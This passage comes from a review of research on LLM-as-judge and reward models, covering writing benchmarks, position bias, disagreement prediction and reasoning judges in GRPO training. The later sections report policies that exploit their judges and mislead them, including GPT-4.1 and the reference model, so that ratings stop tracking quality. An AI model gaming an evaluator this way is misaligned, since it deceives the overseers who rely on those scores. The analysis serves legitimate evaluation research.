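At face value, the original scores suggest that an ordinary instruct model is a far better starting point for a judge of writing than a model distilled mostly on math and code. The two 7B judges are 25 points apart, but they also differ in base model and judge training.

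In the re-run, the gap is 2.4 points, close to the noise. The two tests seem comparable because the R1 start scored almost the same on both. But the instruct start scored 22 points lower in the re-run, and Xu and colleagues don't comment on the difference.

Other details in *Beyond Correctness* also make the higher figure doubtful. Ying and colleagues write in their discussion that the best bilingual reward model reaches only 62.5%, and elsewhere that the best Chinese score of a generative model is 64.5%, but their table gives 81.8% and 73.3%. Both statements would make sense if the instruct start had scored lower in an earlier draft, though that is a guess. The instruct start's score on English scripts is 85.9%, which doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 23. It could be an average over several runs, but the paper doesn't mention one. The January 2026 revision still contains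 these discrepancies.

Presentation order might explain the high score. Ying and colleagues describe testing reward models by comparing two numerical scores, but RM-R1 only outputs which text is better, so they must have shown it both texts in some order. Suppose RM-R1 can identify the preferred text in 19.6% of pairs and, in the rest, picks the text in one position, say the first, 77.4% of the time. It would then score 81.8% if the preferred text always came first, and 59.8% if the order were random.

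That would be a much stronger bias than Xu and colleagues measured in this judge on other tests, where its largest swing between the two orders was 11.9 points. The example would require a swing of 44 points. RRM-7B, another judge that reasons before its verdict, swung by 46.2 points on one test, so the explanation is possible but unproven.

Ying and colleagues conclude that judging subjective quality may require written reasoning. They present 81.8% as the score of generative reward models in general, but it comes from one RM-R1 judge, and the other two average 59.7% in English. If the re-run is right, the reward model with the best English score in their study is RM-Mistral-7B, which writes no reasoning. RM-R1's 14B judge still leads it by seven points in Chinese, and nobody seems to have re-run the Chinese test on the judge trained from an instruct model, which scored 73.3%.

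Part of the contrast with scalar models may also come from an error in the reported scores. AceMath-7B and the 27B Skywork model have the same English scores in seven of eight genres, and both average 46.8%. In the remaining genre, they score 48.0% and 49.0%. Two unrelated models would be unlikely to produce such similar rows, so at least one row is probably a copying mistake. AceMath is a reward model for math solutions, so a reliable score would have shown how well training on math answers prepares a scalar model to judge stories.

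The benchmark also can't show what RM-R1's training added, because Ying and colleagues didn't test the models RM-R1 was trained from. Xu and colleagues offer a somewhat better comparison. Their judge, Rubric-ARM, uses one model to write criteria for a prompt and another to apply them. They trained both with GRPO on general preference pairs, and the judge scored 63.2% on the writing pairs. An earlier version that learned only by imitation reportedly averaged 60.3%, although its genre scores imply about 58%. Reinforcement learning on preferences may therefore have added about three to five points, without a separate stage of math or code training.

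### Newer models, tested in both orders

*LongJudgeBench*, a test of judges on long documents, reuses 263 of the writing pairs. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, which removes the uncertainty about position. They also report how often each judge's verdict changed when the order was reversed.

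When a verdict changes with the order, exactly one of the two is right. If $A$ is the average accuracy and $I$ the share of pairs with a changed verdict, the share that a judge got right in both orders is therefore

$$A_{\text{both}} = A - \frac{I}{2}$$

The last column of the table comes from this formula. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Average accuracy | Verdict changed | Right in both orders |
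|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 63.9 | 21.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 61.6 | 16.0 | 53.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1 | 17.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.7 | 43.0 | 37.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4 | 62.0 | 27.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9 | 10.6 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7 | 46.0 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1 | 78.7 | 11.8 |

For Qwen3-32B, thinking added 2.3 points, or 12 correct verdicts out of 526, which is well within the noise. The number of pairs that the judge got right in both orders barely changed, from 141 to 140. The number it got wrong in both orders fell from 80 to 67, while the number for which its verdict changed with the order rose from 42 to 56. Thinking seems to have made the judge less consistent in some of its wrong verdicts without leading it to the right ones.

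Position bias can also hide some ability to judge writing. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the same verdict in both orders on only 100 pairs, but 72 of those verdicts matched the annotators. GPT-5.2 was consistent on 142 pairs and matched the annotators on 78 of them, slightly better than chance.

A written rubric made little difference for most of these judges. GPT-5.2 gained the most, rising from 52.7% to 57.2%. It may therefore have done poorly without the rubric partly because it lacked the annotators' criteria, although a gain of that size on 263 pairs could be noise.

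None of these newer judges reached 65%, so the low scores in the original study are unlikely to be due only to the age of its models. Models released after June 2026 could do better.

### What training on stories adds

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested judges on stories by people rather than models. They paired stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt and labelled the one with more upvotes as better. The winner had to be the story posted later, so it couldn't win just by having more time to collect votes. They also balanced the lengths, because the winner was the longer story in 65% of the original pairs. The test set has 2,480 pairs from 2023 onward, and the training set has 43,827 older ones.

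Fein and colleagues did not screen the stories for errors as strictly as WritingPreferenceBench does, but when they read 50 pairs, they found that bad grammar and incoherence rarely explained why a story lost. Winners often had a twist or a good joke. For example, a story in which Satan kills God in an asylum lost to a very short one in which a singer finishes to thunderous applause, then opens the "microphone" and pours out shampoo.

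| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained as a judge | 58.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained as a judge | 59.9% |
| o4-mini | 70.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.1% |
| Best scalar model trained on LitBench | 78% |

DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, but R1 had far more training in reasoning. R1 scored one point higher at predicting which story Reddit users would prefer, with a standard error of about 1.3 if the two results are treated as separate samples. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini matched its non-reasoning model GPT-4.1. Large gains in math and code evidently brought little or no gain on this task.

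Training on story preferences made a much larger difference. The best trained judge, an 8B Llama model, scored about 20 points above the untrained Llama judge and five points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much stronger model in general. A generative judge that outputs only the letter of the better story did almost as well, and versions with 1 or 1.5 billion parameters were about as accurate as larger ones. *EnGRICH* (October 2026), a later method for training judges with human critiques, includes LitBench's story preference pairs in its training mixture.

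Fein and colleagues also trained generative judges to write an explanation first, and accuracy fell to 72%. They conclude that step-by-step reasoning adds noise to judgments of stories. Their experiment doesn't quite establish that, because the judges learned to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1, which scores only 70.2% on the same test.

*UniCreative* (2026) reports a contrasting result. Its judge, trained on preference data, writes criteria for each prompt before comparing two texts. It reached 80.7% on what appears to be LitBench, since the comparison scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for trained scalar models match LitBench's. Written reasoning evidently doesn't have to make a model worse at judging stories if the model also learns from preferences.

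The type of judge still seems to matter for writing. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, a scalar Skywork model scored 65.9% on reasoning prompts and 67.7% on writing. A generative judge scored 65.7% on reasoning but 62.4% on writing. One suggested cause is the length of the writing responses, which average 1,454 tokens and may distract a judge with differences in wording and layout. The two judges were also trained differently, so written reasoning may not be what caused the difference between them.

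LitBench's 78% may partly reflect what is popular on Reddit. To test the trained judge on new material, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the judge picked the best and worst from each set. In the 2026 version of the paper, people preferred the judge's best story to its worst 56.4% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with accuracy on upvotes, because individual readers disagree a lot. But the best and worst of 64 stories should be easy to tell apart, and the judge's choice won only a small majority.

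## Reasoning models on questions where people disagree

A judge can pick the response that most people prefer and still be badly wrong about how divided they are. Benchmarks with one label per pair can't detect this mistake. Reasoning training might make it more common, because a math problem has one right answer and the training rewards a model for settling on it. Of two relevant studies, one added misleading cues to see how easily a verdict changes, and the other had models predict how human annotators would split.

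### Claims about majorities and experts

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compares DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model, and an R1-distilled Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers also tested GPT-4o. Each model judged 100 items from each of eight datasets. Four of the datasets contain preference pairs, and the other four contain ten-option exam questions in math, chemistry, history and psychology. The researchers then added a cue favoring a wrong answer and measured accuracy again. The majority cue is a statement such as "90% of people believe option A is better". The authority cue is a statement attributing the wrong answer to a book or a professor.

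The table gives the change in accuracy in points, averaged over the four datasets of each kind.

| Judge | Majority cue, preferences | Majority cue, facts | Authority cue, preferences | Authority cue, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −7.3 | −1.0 | +5.3 | −6.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −36.5 | +0.5 | −0.8 | −13.8 |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | −27.8 | −3.0 | +3.0 | −19.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −32.5 | −3.3 | −0.3 | −22.0 |
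| DeepSeek-R1 | −20.5 | −2.3 | +2.5 | −11.3 |

Under the majority cue, R1 and V3 were both far steadier on facts than on preferences, so reasoning training can't be the main reason for the difference. R1 lost 12 points less than V3 on preference pairs and only one point less on facts. Wang, Lou and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that reasoning and non-reasoning models are about equally vulnerable on preferences and that reasoning models do better on facts. R1 did get many more math questions right than V3 with the cue present (82% against 54%), but it was already ahead by 92% to 56% without it.

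Cited authority reversed the pattern, lowering every model's accuracy on factual questions but barely affecting the preference pairs. The cues may not have been equally strong, though. In the published preference example, a book title follows one answer, while in the history example, a Harvard professor states which answer is correct. Ordinary judges have the same weakness. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) found that authority cues lowered the scores given by Llama-3.1-8B most on knowledge questions.

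Answer order also affected R1's accuracy less on factual questions than on preference pairs. On preference pairs, R1 was 11 points more accurate when the right answer came second. On chemistry questions, it scored 92% with the right answer first and 91% with it last. Wang, Lou and colleagues suspect that reasoning training teaches models to favor later answers, since conclusions usually come after reasoning. But V3's bias toward the second answer on preference pairs was about three times as large as R1's, at 34.5 points.

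The factual results are noisy. Without any cue, the distilled Llama scored 37% on math in one experiment and 57% in another. Both R1 models also have identical history and psychology results under the majority cue, which looks like a copying error. Leaving out history only slightly changes their averages, though.

The preference pairs are a poor test of disagreement, too. One set compares Python programs, and another tests factual accuracy. A third has separate columns for ChatGPT's and Llama-2-13B's answers, according to Baselight's *Intel Orca Dialogue Pairs*, so its labels may only record which model wrote the response. Where a label does record what people like, a claim about what 90% of them prefer is relevant evidence, so a judge isn't obviously wrong to give it some weight.

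### Predicting how annotators split

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested whether models could predict disagreement by giving them the annotation guidelines and asking what share of annotators would give an item a positive label. The items came from five datasets, covering preferences between chatbot responses (HelpSteer2), hate speech, and positive, negative and ambiguous emotions in online posts. They compared the R1 series with ordinary models at five sizes, from 8 to 671 billion parameters. The ordinary models answered either directly or after written reasoning. They tested every model both with and without five labelled examples.

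The error is the average of $|p_d - \hat{p}_d|$, where $p_d$ is the share of annotators who label item $d$ positive and $\hat{p}_d$ is the model's prediction. The table gives this error in percentage points, averaged over the model sizes, for contested items, where between a third and a half of the annotators chose the minority label.

| Model | Chat preferences, no examples | All five datasets, no examples | Chat preferences, with examples | All five datasets, with examples |
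|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, direct answer | 27.2 | 26.0 | 28.4 | 24.3 |
| Ordinary, written reasoning | 20.2 | 21.1 | 27.9 | 23.8 |
| R1 series | 24.0 | 24.6 | 28.6 | 26.4 |

The R1 series beat its ordinary counterparts in only 9 of 50 matched comparisons on questions where people disagree. Writing out their reasoning helped the ordinary models, so written reasoning doesn't seem to be the problem. Without examples in the prompt, the R1 series did better than ordinary models that answered directly.

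These errors are all large. A model that always answered 50% would be off by at most 16.7 points on contested items, which is better than every average in the table. A low error on this test can therefore come from hedging as easily as from insight. ModernBERT, a small model that Ni and colleagues trained on human labels, had an error of only 9.4 points on contested chat pairs, but on a random sample of chat pairs its predictions had almost no correlation (0.003) with how much people disagreed.

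That correlation is the better test of whether a model can tell which items divide people. It compares the variance of the human labels, $p_d(1-p_d)$, with the variance the model predicts. On average, the R1 series did slightly better than ordinary models with written reasoning on four of the five datasets. The exception was chat preferences, where its correlation was 0.136 against 0.177 without examples. The difference over all matched comparisons was not significant. So the R1 models seem roughly as able as the others to recognize a divisive item, but worse at predicting a close split when there is one.

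The wording of the task also mattered. When Ni and colleagues asked for the most likely label and sampled ten answers, the R1 series predicted the majority better in 62.5% of comparisons. When they asked for the share of annotators, it predicted the majority better in only 36%. They also read 40 cases in which R1 and V3 made different predictions. In 85% of these, R1's prediction relied on everyone applying the guidelines in the same way, while V3's took into account how people's backgrounds might differ.

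Ni and colleagues suggest that training on problems with a single answer causes this. Their comparison can't establish it, because four of the five R1 models are distilled and had no reinforcement learning.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward favors one answer

The suggested cause does have a clear mathematical basis. Suppose that a share $p$ of people prefer response A, that each training label records one person's choice, and that the judge picks A with probability $q$. With a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is

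$$R(q) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = (1-p) + (2p-1)q$$

This is linear in $q$, so if $p$ is even slightly above one half, the reward is highest at $q = 1$ and the judge does best by always picking A. *SanSi* (2026), which describes a model for making quick decisions, notes that such a reward trains the answer rather than the probability.

The table uses an example pair of responses on which people split 60 to 40. Its last column gives the expected squared error (the Brier score), $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$, where $p$ is the true share of people who prefer one of the responses and $q$ is the judge's probability for that response. The error is lowest when $q = p$.

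| Judge's probability for A | Verdict | Expected reward | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Tie | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 60% | A | 0.52 | 0.240 |
| 95% | A | 0.59 | 0.363 |
| 100% | A | 0.60 | 0.400 |

A judge that returns 95 to 5 for A correctly picks the majority's choice, since 60% of people prefer A. But it overestimates the share who prefer A by 35 points, and its squared error is larger than that of a judge that always answers 50%. The reward is still higher for 95% than for the accurate 60%.

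Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which limits the convergence. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the best policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$. For a judge that starts at 50 to 50 on this pair, that gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = e^{(0.6-0.4)/\beta}$$

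With $\beta = 0.068$, the ratio is about 19, or 95 to 5. A weaker penalty makes the judge more extreme. GRPO rescales its rewards, so the exact numbers would differ, but the direction is the same.

The argument applies most directly to judges like J1 and RM-R1, which learned from preference pairs with one label each. For a model trained only on math, the argument also assumes that the habit of converging on one answer, which is correct for math problems, carries over to questions without a single right answer. Ni and colleagues' results are consistent with this but don't prove it.

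Two methods change the reward so that the judge has no incentive to always pick the majority's answer. *SanSi* subtracts the model's own probability from the reward. If 60% of people prefer A but the judge picks it 95% of the time, picking A earns $0.6 - 0.95 = -0.35$ on average and picking B earns $0.4 - 0.05 = +0.35$, so training pushes the judge toward B until it picks A 60% of the time. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) has the judge state a probability and rewards it by the squared error or a logarithmic score. Both methods can learn from single votes, so they don't need several annotators for each pair.

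### Whether written reasoning narrows the verdicts

Written reasoning could also narrow the spread of a judge's verdicts without special training. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured the probabilities that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each possible verdict, with and without writing an explanation first. The spread was smaller with the explanation in all 12 comparisons. The standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1 when GPT-4o rated single responses from RewardBench, and from 0.065 to 0.002 when it chose between two responses.

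This narrowing sometimes discarded useful information. Llama's ratings, averaged over its probabilities, identified the better RewardBench response 79.3% of the time without an explanation and 72.7% with one. But when Llama chose directly between the two responses, the explanation raised its accuracy from 68.6% to 74.2%.

Wang, Zhang and Choi measured the spread after a single explanation, the one built from the most probable words. With a different explanation, the judge might have reached the other verdict. The full spread includes these differences between explanations, so the study probably overstates how much of the spread disappears.

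In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a more favorable effect in seven reasoning models. They used ChaosNLI, in which 100 people labelled each item, for example by deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In 19 of 21 comparisons, the models' probabilities were closer to the human split after reasoning than before. A narrower distribution can be closer to people's answers if the model initially favors the wrong answer.

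They also gave each model reasoning that the others had written. On one of the three sets of items, the choice of reasoning text explained 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 9% of the variation in distance from the human split. Most of the variation in distance depended on which model read the text. The reasoning determined the top answer but had little effect on how much probability the model gave the alternatives. The task was mostly about what sentences imply, so it is uncertain whether the same holds for judging the quality of a response.

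A model's reasoning may contain signs of disagreement among people that its final answer leaves out. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) asked models and people how likely various conclusions were. Gemini 3 reasoned longer on items where people disagreed more, with a correlation of 0.50. But the models' answers matched the human distribution less well than one group of people's answers matched another's.

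*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a result close to the 60-to-40 example. Seven readers compared short stories that GPT-5 and GPT-4o wrote for the same 20 prompts. GPT-5 received 60.0% of the votes, while a panel of AI judges preferred its story every time. If three in five readers had favored GPT-5 on every prompt, the judges would have agreed with the majority each time. But the judges also preferred R1's story to V3's in 95% of pairs, although R1 received only 42.9% of the readers' votes, so they were wrong about the overall winner as well as the margin.

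Reasoning training can't be the only cause of such lopsided verdicts, because the panel included Llama models without it. The scoring method also exaggerated the judges' preferences. They rated each story from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the higher score as a win, however small the difference. GPT-5's average lead was only about half a point.

### When a correct majority is enough

Many uses of a judge only need to identify the better response. A developer who wants to show users the better of two responses should pick the one most people prefer, whether they split 60 to 40 or 95 to 5. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) offers some support for relying on majorities. Its judge of written arguments agreed with the majority of human raters 72.0% of the time. In 84.1% of comparisons with a left-out rater, the judge matched the rest of the group at least as well as that rater did.

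The judge's probability matters when someone acts on the size of the margin. If one chatbot wins 60% of the votes on each of 100 prompts, a judge that always picks the majority's choice will give it 100 wins to 0. That ranks the chatbots correctly but greatly exaggerates the gap between them. A developer who sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers would also miss a pair that people disagree on if the judge puts it at 95 to 5.

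A judge's stated confidence doesn't necessarily help identify questions where people disagree. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026), a judge's average confidence on ChaosNLI was above 90 out of 100, but the error in its predictions of how annotators would split was three times what sampling noise could explain. This is partly because confidence can reflect how sure the judge is of what most people prefer, rather than how large that majority is. A judge may be justifiably 95% sure that most people prefer A, even if only 60% of them do.

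Errors in the margin can also carry over into a reward model that learns from the judge's probabilities. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward between two responses is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. A 60-to-40 split gives a difference of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, and a 95-to-5 verdict gives $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$, about seven times as much. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows that such errors, when correlated with particular features of the responses, can move the learned reward away from what people want. For example, if a judge is overconfident mainly about friendly answers, the reward model will overvalue friendliness, even if the judge picks the majority's choice on every pair.

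## Reasoning judges used to train other models

A developer can also use a judge's scores as the reward for training another model, which papers call the policy. This is a harder test of a judge than a benchmark, because the policy keeps changing its answers in whatever way raises its score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges with and without reasoning for this use. The reasoning judges did better, but only after they had been trained to imitate another model's reasoning about open-ended answers.

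### A model in place of people

Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as the standard for true preference in their experiment. This reference model rated answers to a broad mix of instructions on a scale from 0 to 9. They then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 examples to predict its scores.

Each of these judges supplied the reward for training three small chat models with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps on 117,000 other instructions. The reference model then scored the trained models' answers to 1,000 new instructions. If a judge has learned the reference model's preferences well, the chat models trained with it should also get high scores from the reference model.

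The judges without reasoning learned to output a score at once. The reasoning judges first imitated the reference model's written reasoning along with its scores, and then went through GRPO with the reward

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

where $s$ is the reference's score and $\hat{s}$ the judge's. A judge that is off by one point gets 0.99, and one that is off by three gets 0.89. Liu and colleagues report that this second stage mainly fixed the format, cutting the share of malformed judgments from 5–10% to under 1%. Most of what these judges learned about good answers must therefore have come from imitation.

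### Similar scores on a fixed test

In a smaller version of the experiment, the judges compared two answers. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which Qwen3-8B picked the answer that the reference preferred.

| Qwen3-8B as judge | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79.8 | 85.0 |
| After training | 90.0 | 94.8 |

Reasoning added about five points in both rows, and training added about ten in both columns. Only the first row isolates the effect of written reasoning, as the earlier comparisons of thinking modes did, because the reasoning judge in the second row was also trained on the reference model's reasoning.

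The main judges scored one answer at a time, so Liu and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average squared difference between the judge's score and the reference's for the same answer, and $D_e$ is the difference expected if the scores were paired at random. The paper multiplies alpha by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. These figures are not percentages of correct verdicts, so they can't be compared with those in the first table.

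| Judge | What it learned from the reference | Agreement | Result in policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | Scores | 87.82 | Policies exploit the judge |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | Scores and written criteria | 89.72 | Policies exploit the judge |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | Scores | 85.10 | Policies exploit the judge |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | Scores | 85.99 | Policies exploit the judge |
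| 4B, reasoning | Scores and reasoning | 85.94 | Reference rates policies highly |
| 8B, reasoning | Scores and reasoning | 89.34 | Reference rates policies highly |

A policy exploits a judge when it earns high scores from that judge but not from the reference. The 14B judge with rubrics agreed with the reference most, but it failed. The 8B judge trained only with GRPO and the 4B judge that imitated the reference's reasoning had almost the same agreement with the reference, but the policies trained with them had very different results.

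### What the policies learned

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually received the top score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the reference fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. With the 14B judge, a penalty for moving away from the starting model made no real difference at any of the four strengths tested.

For policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that these policies scored well by misleading the judges, including GPT-4.1 on a separate public benchmark, so a high rating from the reference judge did not mean that an answer was better.

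Imitation of the reference may explain both outcomes. A judge that reasons like the reference probably makes the same mistakes, so a policy that exploits them also scores well with the reference. A judge that learned only from scores makes mistakes of its own, and the policy's gains disappear when the reference does the scoring. If this explanation is right, the experiment measured how faithfully a judge copies the reference more than how well it recognizes good answers. Liu and colleagues didn't test the explanation directly.

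Even though the 1.7B reasoning judge was trained by imitation, policies trained with it also got worse eventually. They declined less than policies trained with its non-reasoning counterpart.

The length of the imitated reasoning also mattered. Liu and colleagues trained three 8B judges on reasoning that the reference model generated at different effort settings.

| Reasoning effort | Average tokens | Agreement |
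|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.88 |
| Medium | 200 | 85.99 |
| High | 982 | 89.34 |

Policies exploited the low-effort judge most, and the high-effort judge produced the policies that the reference rated highest. But the low-effort judge was at a disadvantage because it was trained on only 125,000 examples. The researchers kept only those on which brief reasoning led to the same score as long reasoning, and these were probably the easier ones. The medium-effort judge had 165,000 examples, about as many as the high-effort judge, so comparing those two better isolates the effect of reasoning effort.

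### Little sign of transfer

The closest thing to a test of transfer is a baseline in which Qwen3-4B, which could already reason at length, judged with reasoning but without training on the reference's scores. The policies quickly earned higher scores from this judge, but their scores from the reference improved only a little. Liu and colleagues tried this with one size of judge, so a larger model without that training might have done better.

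Training judges with GRPO on the reference's scores didn't close the gap. Policies still exploited these judges, even though the judges had general reasoning ability and more than 100,000 labelled examples from the open-ended domain. Success depended on imitating the reference's reasoning about open-ended answers. That is training in the target domain, so it can't count as transfer from math or code. The same is true of training on the teachers' traces in RM-R1.

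Every Qwen3 judge had already been trained on math and code, so this doesn't show that such training was useless. To measure its contribution, researchers could train one judge to imitate the reference's reasoning only on math answers and another only on open-ended ones, then train policies with each.

*R-Align* reports new figures on RM-R1 that fit this account. Gemini 3 Pro wrote reference reasons for each label and checked whether a judge's reasons matched them. On PPE's votes, the two 32B RM-R1 judges were about equally accurate, at 65.6% for the one trained from an instruct model and 64.9% for the one trained from an R1-distilled model. But when their verdicts were correct, the instruct-based judge's reasons failed to match 30.0% of the time, compared with 46.5% for the R1-based judge. This is only weak evidence that the instruct-based judge's reasons were better, because it had learned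 to imitate reasoning by o3 and Claude, which may simply resemble Gemini's.

### Why accuracy misses the problem

Suppose a judge badly overrates one answer in a thousand. The agreement test had 738 examples, so on average it would contain fewer than one such answer. Policy training runs for up to 1,200 steps with at least 1,024 answers in each, so a full run produces more than 1.2 million answers. The judge would overrate about 1,200 of them even if the policy never changed.

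GRPO also makes these answers more common. If the judge gives one of eight sampled answers an undeserved 9 and the others a 5, that answer's advantage is +2.65 and each of the others' is −0.38, so training makes the policy more likely to produce the overrated answer.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some ranking errors do little harm in training and some even help. Weighting errors by their harm usually made accuracy a better predictor of the trained model's performance, but the correlation could still be weak. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that benchmark accuracy is a much better guide when a judge only picks the best of several answers than when it is used for training. That makes sense, because in the first case the model writing the answers doesn't learn from the judge's choices.

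In *R-Align*, Qwen3-14B and the reasoning judge RRM-32B scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks, but a Qwen3-8B policy improved when trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge and collapsed when trained with RRM-32B. On HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on reasons that missed the point, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's.

Across seven judges, accuracy correlated only 0.22 to 0.38 with the policies' average performance, depending on the benchmark. When a verdict counted only if its reasons also matched, the correlation was 0.92 to 0.96. Much of this difference comes from one judge, RRM-32B. Without it, the published scores give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy alone and 0.81 to 0.92 for accuracy with matching reasons. Checking the reasons still seems to help, but ordinary accuracy predicts policy performance better than the seven-judge correlations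 suggest.

The same study found better results from reinforcement learning on labels alone than Liu and colleagues did. On WildBench, a test of chat answers, the policy scored 79.4 when the judge was the untrained 8B model and 84.3 when that judge had been trained on labels. Rewarding the judge for sound reasons as well raised the policy's score to 89.2. However, an AI judge scores WildBench answers, so these gains are open to the same doubt as those in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

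A less accurate judge can also train a better model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained small models to answer medical and scientific questions, with a judge checking each answer against a list of criteria. When a 20-billion-parameter judge gave ratings from 0 to 10 instead of true-or-false verdicts, its accuracy fell in all four settings, but the models trained with it scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings produce fewer ties between answers, which gives GRPO more training signal. Most of the improvements were around one or two points on a 100-point scale.

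Zhang and colleagues also varied when the judge wrote its critique. Writing it before the verdict gave the best policy in only 3 of 16 settings, while writing it afterwards did so in 12. They suggest that a weak judge's mistaken critique can lead it to the wrong verdict. The critiques were short and the judges had no special training in writing them, so the result provides little evidence about long reasoning.

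Judge accuracy still matters. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found that, on grade-school math, policies exploited judges less deeply when the judges were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* reports that giving judges good reference answers improved both the judges' accuracy and the models they trained.

### A later test on stories

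The closest later experiment, in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, partly contradicts Liu and colleagues. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of creative writing. Their reference judge was a 32B Qwen3 model trained on LitBench's story votes, and it agreed with held-out votes 79% of the time. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its verdicts, either using GRPO with written reasoning or by imitating the verdicts alone.

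The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. At 4B, GRPO raised accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%. But the judges without reasoning trained better policies in seven of eight pairings, according to the reference. Their average lead at the policies' best point was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about two comparisons in three. A reasoning judge could also become less useful for training as its accuracy improved. One version with 79.2% accuracy produced a stronger policy than a later version with 82.3%.

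The reasoning judges here had no reference reasoning to imitate, so their weak results agree with what Liu and colleagues found for judges trained only with GRPO. The success of the non-reasoning judges is harder to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' findings. In both studies, the judge most like the reference may do best. Liu and colleagues' reference reasons at length, and the successful judges copied its reasoning. The reference for stories gives only a verdict, and so did the judges that did well on stories. Raychev and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that their reference and the non-reasoning judges share preferences from their original models.

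The training also differed. Raychev and colleagues used an online form of DPO and followed the policies for about 460 steps, while Liu and colleagues saw the sharpest gains only after 700. The result on stories is uncertain because a second, larger judge preferred the policies trained without reasoning in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance.

### The missing human check

Both experiments use a model as the reference, so neither shows which judge trains policies that people prefer. The problem is especially serious for Liu and colleagues, because their reference model was misled. They call for judges that adapt as the policy changes. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) does this by updating the judge alongside the policy. Its policy scored 9.2 points higher on Arena-Hard and 3.4 points higher on WritingBench than one trained with a much larger judge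 using fixed rubrics. The scores came from GPT-4.1, which Liu and colleagues' policies had misled.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, broke annotators' written explanations into separate points and rewarded a judge both for making those points and for choosing the response the annotators chose. Policies trained with this judge did better on Arena-Hard than those trained with a judge that learned only from the annotators' choices, including a 7% improvement in creative writing. Although the training used human explanations, an AI judge still decided which policy was better.

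LMArena's *Preference Proxy Evaluations* describes a more direct check, in which researchers train one base model with several reward models and have people vote on the resulting models' answers. Applying this check to Liu and colleagues' judges would show whether reasoning training helps judges train models whose answers people prefer.
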